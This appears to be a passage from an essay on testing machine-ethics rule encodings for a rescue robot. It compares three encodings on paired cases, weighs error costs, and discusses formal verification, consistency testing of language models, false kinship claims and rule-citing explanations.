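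Disputed cases can still reveal inconsistency, because some requirements hold whether or not kinship justifies extra harm. A program that lets an agent kill a bystander to save someone should also let him break the bystander's leg to save the same person. If it lets him break a bystander's leg to save a stranger, it should let him do so to save a relative.

### Three encodings on the same cases

The pairs contain twelve different cases with agreed verdicts. The table below shows the results of applying three encodings to them by hand, with a cross marking each error. The literal rule is the two-line program, which forbids pushing anyone except a relative whom the push takes out of danger. R1 to R5 are the defeasible rules without the later correction, R6. The kin-weight program counts a life as 10, a broken leg as 6 and a bruise as 1, multiplies effects on relatives by 30, and permits any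 push with a total above zero.

| Case | Right verdict | Literal rule | R1 to R5 | Kin weight of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stranger, no danger | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden (−1) |
| 2: relative, no danger | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden (−30) |
| 3: relative pushed clear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted (270) |
| 4: stranger pushed clear | Permitted | Forbidden ✗ | Permitted | Permitted (9) |
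| 3, but a shout would work | Forbidden | Permitted ✗ | Forbidden | Permitted (270) ✗ |
| 4, but a shout would work | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted (9) ✗ |
| 5b: bystander bruised, relative saved | Permitted | Forbidden ✗ | Forbidden ✗ | Permitted (299) |
| 5b, but a stranger saved | Permitted | Forbidden ✗ | Forbidden ✗ | Permitted (9) |
| Shield bruised, relative saved | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted (299) ✗ |
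| 5a: shield's leg broken, relative saved | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted (294) ✗ |
| 5a, but a stranger saved | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted (4) ✗ |
| 3, but kinship unknown | Permitted | Forbidden ✗ | Permitted | Permitted (9 to 270) |

The literal rule gets seven verdicts right. Its condition `relative(B,A)` causes the errors in Case 4 and in Case 3 with kinship unknown, since the program treats a missing family record as proof that the person is a stranger. The rule also fails in both versions of Case 5b because it has no variable for a third person, and in Case 3 with a shout because it doesn't check for alternatives.

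The rule correctly forbids pushing a stranger when a shout would work, but only because it forbids pushing strangers in all cases. Deleting `relative(B,A)` to correct Case 4 would make this verdict wrong. Comparing the pair of cases exposes the problem before that change is made, because adding the shout should have changed the verdict and didn't.

R1 to R5 produce ten correct verdicts and two wrong ones. Both errors involve a bruised bystander, because R5 forbids any harm to a third party, however slight, and no rule permits knocking someone aside to save a stranger. Adding R6, which permits minor harm as a side effect of saving someone, corrects both.

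The kin-weight program also gets seven right but makes different errors. It permits a needless push because it compares pushing only with doing nothing. Choosing the option with the highest total would correct this, since saving the relative with a shout scores 300 and the push scores 270. The errors about shields remain even with a kin weight of 1, and correcting them requires the ban on harm as a means.

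If we score only whether the verdict changes or stays the same within each pair as it should, the literal rule passes four of the ten pairs, R1 to R5 pass nine, and the kin weight passes seven. The kin weight does better on this measure because some of its errors are consistent. For example, it permits an agent to use a shield to save either a relative or a stranger, and the pair passes because the two wrong verdicts match. A tester therefore has to check the verdicts as well as the pairs.

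In the disputed cases, the literal rule and R1 to R5 forbid every serious injury to a bystander. The kin weight permits knocking a bystander aside and breaking his leg to save anyone, but permits killing him only to save a relative. All three meet the two consistency requirements. In Case 6, R1 to R5 permit saving the stranger and the literal rule forbids it. The kin weight also forbids it, because losing the relative makes the total 10 − 300 = −290.

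With R6 added, the defeasible rules get all twelve verdicts and all ten pairs right. But R6 was added to correct one of these cases, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule writer should have someone else write further cases and keep them secret until the rules are finished. Even then, no test set will be complete. Bench-Capon (2019) argues in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* that foreseeing every exception is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence of an act.

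### How costly each kind of error is

A false permission allows a push that the rule should forbid, and a false prohibition forbids a push that the rule should permit. The literal rule produces one false permission and four false prohibitions, R1 to R5 produce two false prohibitions, and the kin weight produces five false permissions.

Which encoding is best depends on the relative cost of these errors. The costs below are invented, and the totals assume that all twelve cases are equally common:

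| Cost of a false permission | Cost of a false prohibition | Literal rule | R1 to R5 | Kin weight of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 21 | 10 | 5 |

The kin weight has the lowest total once a false prohibition counts more than 2.5 times as much as a false permission. The literal rule never has the lowest total, because it makes both of the errors that R1 to R5 make and three others.

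Doing nothing when in doubt is not always safer, because in Case 5b someone dies if the robot wrongly refuses to bruise a bystander.

Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity and frequency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that robots encounter 20 rescues that require bruising a bystander, 100 in which a shout would be enough, and five in which only a human shield would work. Under R1 to R5, the robots let 20 people die, for a total harm of 20 × 10 = 200. Under the kin weight, they cause 100 needless bruises and use five people as shields. If each use of a shield has a net harm of *s*, after allowing for the life it saves, the total is 100 + 5*s*. The kin weight therefore results in less harm if *s* is below 20, which is twice the harm of a death.

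Someone who thinks nobody should be used as a shield, whatever the consequences, will reject that calculation. The writer doesn't have to choose between these encodings, because R6 prevents the 20 deaths without permitting anyone to be pushed needlessly or used as a shield.

### What a proof can establish

Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always meets a stated requirement. In one method, model checking, software explores every possible run of the program.

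*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, applies this method to a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. The program has a ranked list of ethical concerns. When its normal plans fail, it requests new plans, each labeled with the concerns it might violate, and compares the most serious violations first. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The program turns left, which could damage the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right could damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff, and going straight could hit a manned aircraft.

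For the proof, they used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any moment. They verified that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated a concern at least as serious. Checking each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the model.

R1 to R5 are simple enough to check by hand. They depend on four yes-or-no facts, which gives 16 combinations. In the eight where a warning would be enough, R3 forbids the push. The other eight are:

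| Whom the push saves | No third party harmed | Third party harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the person pushed nor a relative | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A relative, but not the person pushed | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The person pushed, but no relative | Permitted | No verdict |
| The person pushed and a relative | Permitted | No verdict |

This proves that the rules never permit a push when a warning would be enough. It also finds two gaps. One is the earlier case of the daughter who knocks a cyclist off his bike, which it finds without anyone having to supply the example.

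The table also reveals a mistake that the twelve test cases missed. If a harmless nudge would move a bystander out of the way, the agent may nudge him to reach a relative but not to reach a stranger. R6 corrects this too, provided the writer defines "only minor side harm" to include no harm.

A proof can't establish that the rules are right. We could prove just as rigorously that the literal rule always forbids pushing a stranger out of the way of a car. The printed code for the runway scenario lists the ranks in the opposite order from the text, apparently by mistake, so that hitting a manned aircraft is the least serious violation. A program using those ranks would go straight ahead, and a proof that it obeyed the ranking would still succeed.

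*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* distinguishes checking that a program implements its rules correctly from checking the rules themselves against specific scenarios. Its example is a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect and has to evacuate people from a fire in the dark. The designers gave the lights a value of −1 because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program classed turning them on as a harmful means to a good end and would not evacuate the house. A ban on harm as a means could similarly forbid a father to trample a flower bed to reach his daughter, unless it covers only harm to people.

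The proof also depends on the information the program receives. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that their program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If a robot mistakes a parked van for a moving one, it can follow verified rules and still push someone unnecessarily.

Their ranking would need another change to handle pushing, because it records whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly. Under "do not harm people", bruising the daughter and letting the car kill her could count as equal violations.

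### Testing a language model

No one can list every description a language model might receive, so a tester has to sample them. The model may also give different answers to the same question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were at fault. When given the same conflict again, the four models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 percent of the time. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within that range, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent.

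A tester should run each case several times before concluding that an edit changed the verdict, and should have the father, the daughter and a bystander each describe the same push. The question has to stay the same, but the word for the relationship can vary. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* used several words for each relationship, such as "parent" and "sibling", which helps show whether a result depends on one word.

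In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat messages to 1,000 moral scenarios, and eight models still identified largely the same morally relevant features. This is compatible with the less encouraging results about verdicts, because a model can notice the same facts each time and weigh them differently. The finding is a further reason to have a language model report the facts and a short program apply the rules.

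Another method is to translate a model's answers into logic and look for contradictions. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, did this with three small open models and found contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. However, their questions varied the moral tension slightly as well as the wording, so some of the differences may have been reasonable. A tester who wants to show that a model is inconsistent has to be sure that the edit is irrelevant, for example by changing a car's color rather than its speed.

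### False claims of kinship

If a rule favors relatives, people have a reason to lie about who is related to whom. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a similar problem with a hospital robot that responds to patients' requests. They keep the robot from learning how urgent each request is, because patients might claim that everything is urgent. The robot instead estimates urgency from known probabilities.

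One way to test a family exemption is to add the false claim "that's my brother!" to each case. Under the literal rule, the passer-by in Case 4 may save the stranger only by telling this lie, and must otherwise leave him in the road. When a harmless lie improves a rule's verdict, the rule probably has the wrong condition. The lie changes none of the twelve verdicts under R1 to R5, but with the kin weight it raises the value of one life from 10 to 300.

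If the program uses a list of relatives made in advance, the tester can check that it ignores claims of kinship by using a listed relative whom nobody mentions and an unlisted person whom someone claims as a brother. Only the listed relative should get priority in Case 6. The drawback of a list is that a real brother who isn't on it loses his priority, just as he would if a recognition system failed to identify him.

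Tests should cover pleas as well as lies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding a sentence in which the narrator defends himself often made models blame him more. A tester could add "he's family, I had no choice" to Case 5a and check that the verdict stays the same.

### Explanations that name the rule

A program should report which rule decided the case and which facts the rule used. Baum and colleagues propose using the same ranked principles to choose an action and to explain it, so that the explanation reflects the actual decision. In the aircraft program, Dennis and colleagues record which concerns a chosen plan violates, in a form that other software can read.

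The pairs can test these explanations. If a robot says it pushed a girl clear "because a car was about to hit her", removing the car should change the verdict. If it says "because she is my user's daughter", replacing her with a stranger should change it.

We can't tell from Case 3 alone which rule matters, because R2 and R4 both permit the push and deleting either one leaves it permitted. Across the full set of cases, R4 is dispensable, as it is in the six standard cases, but deleting R2 makes the program forbid the rescue in Case 4 and in Case 3 with kinship unknown. The explanation for Case 3 should therefore cite R2.

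Testing a language model's explanation this way is even more important, because the model may produce it to fit a verdict it has already reached. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They recommend changing both relevant and irrelevant details in each test question to tell the two apart.

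For Case 5b, a useful explanation would be that R6 overrode R5 because the push would save a life and the robot expected the bystander to get only a bruise. If he broke his wrist, he could then challenge the robot's estimate of the injury without disputing the rule.
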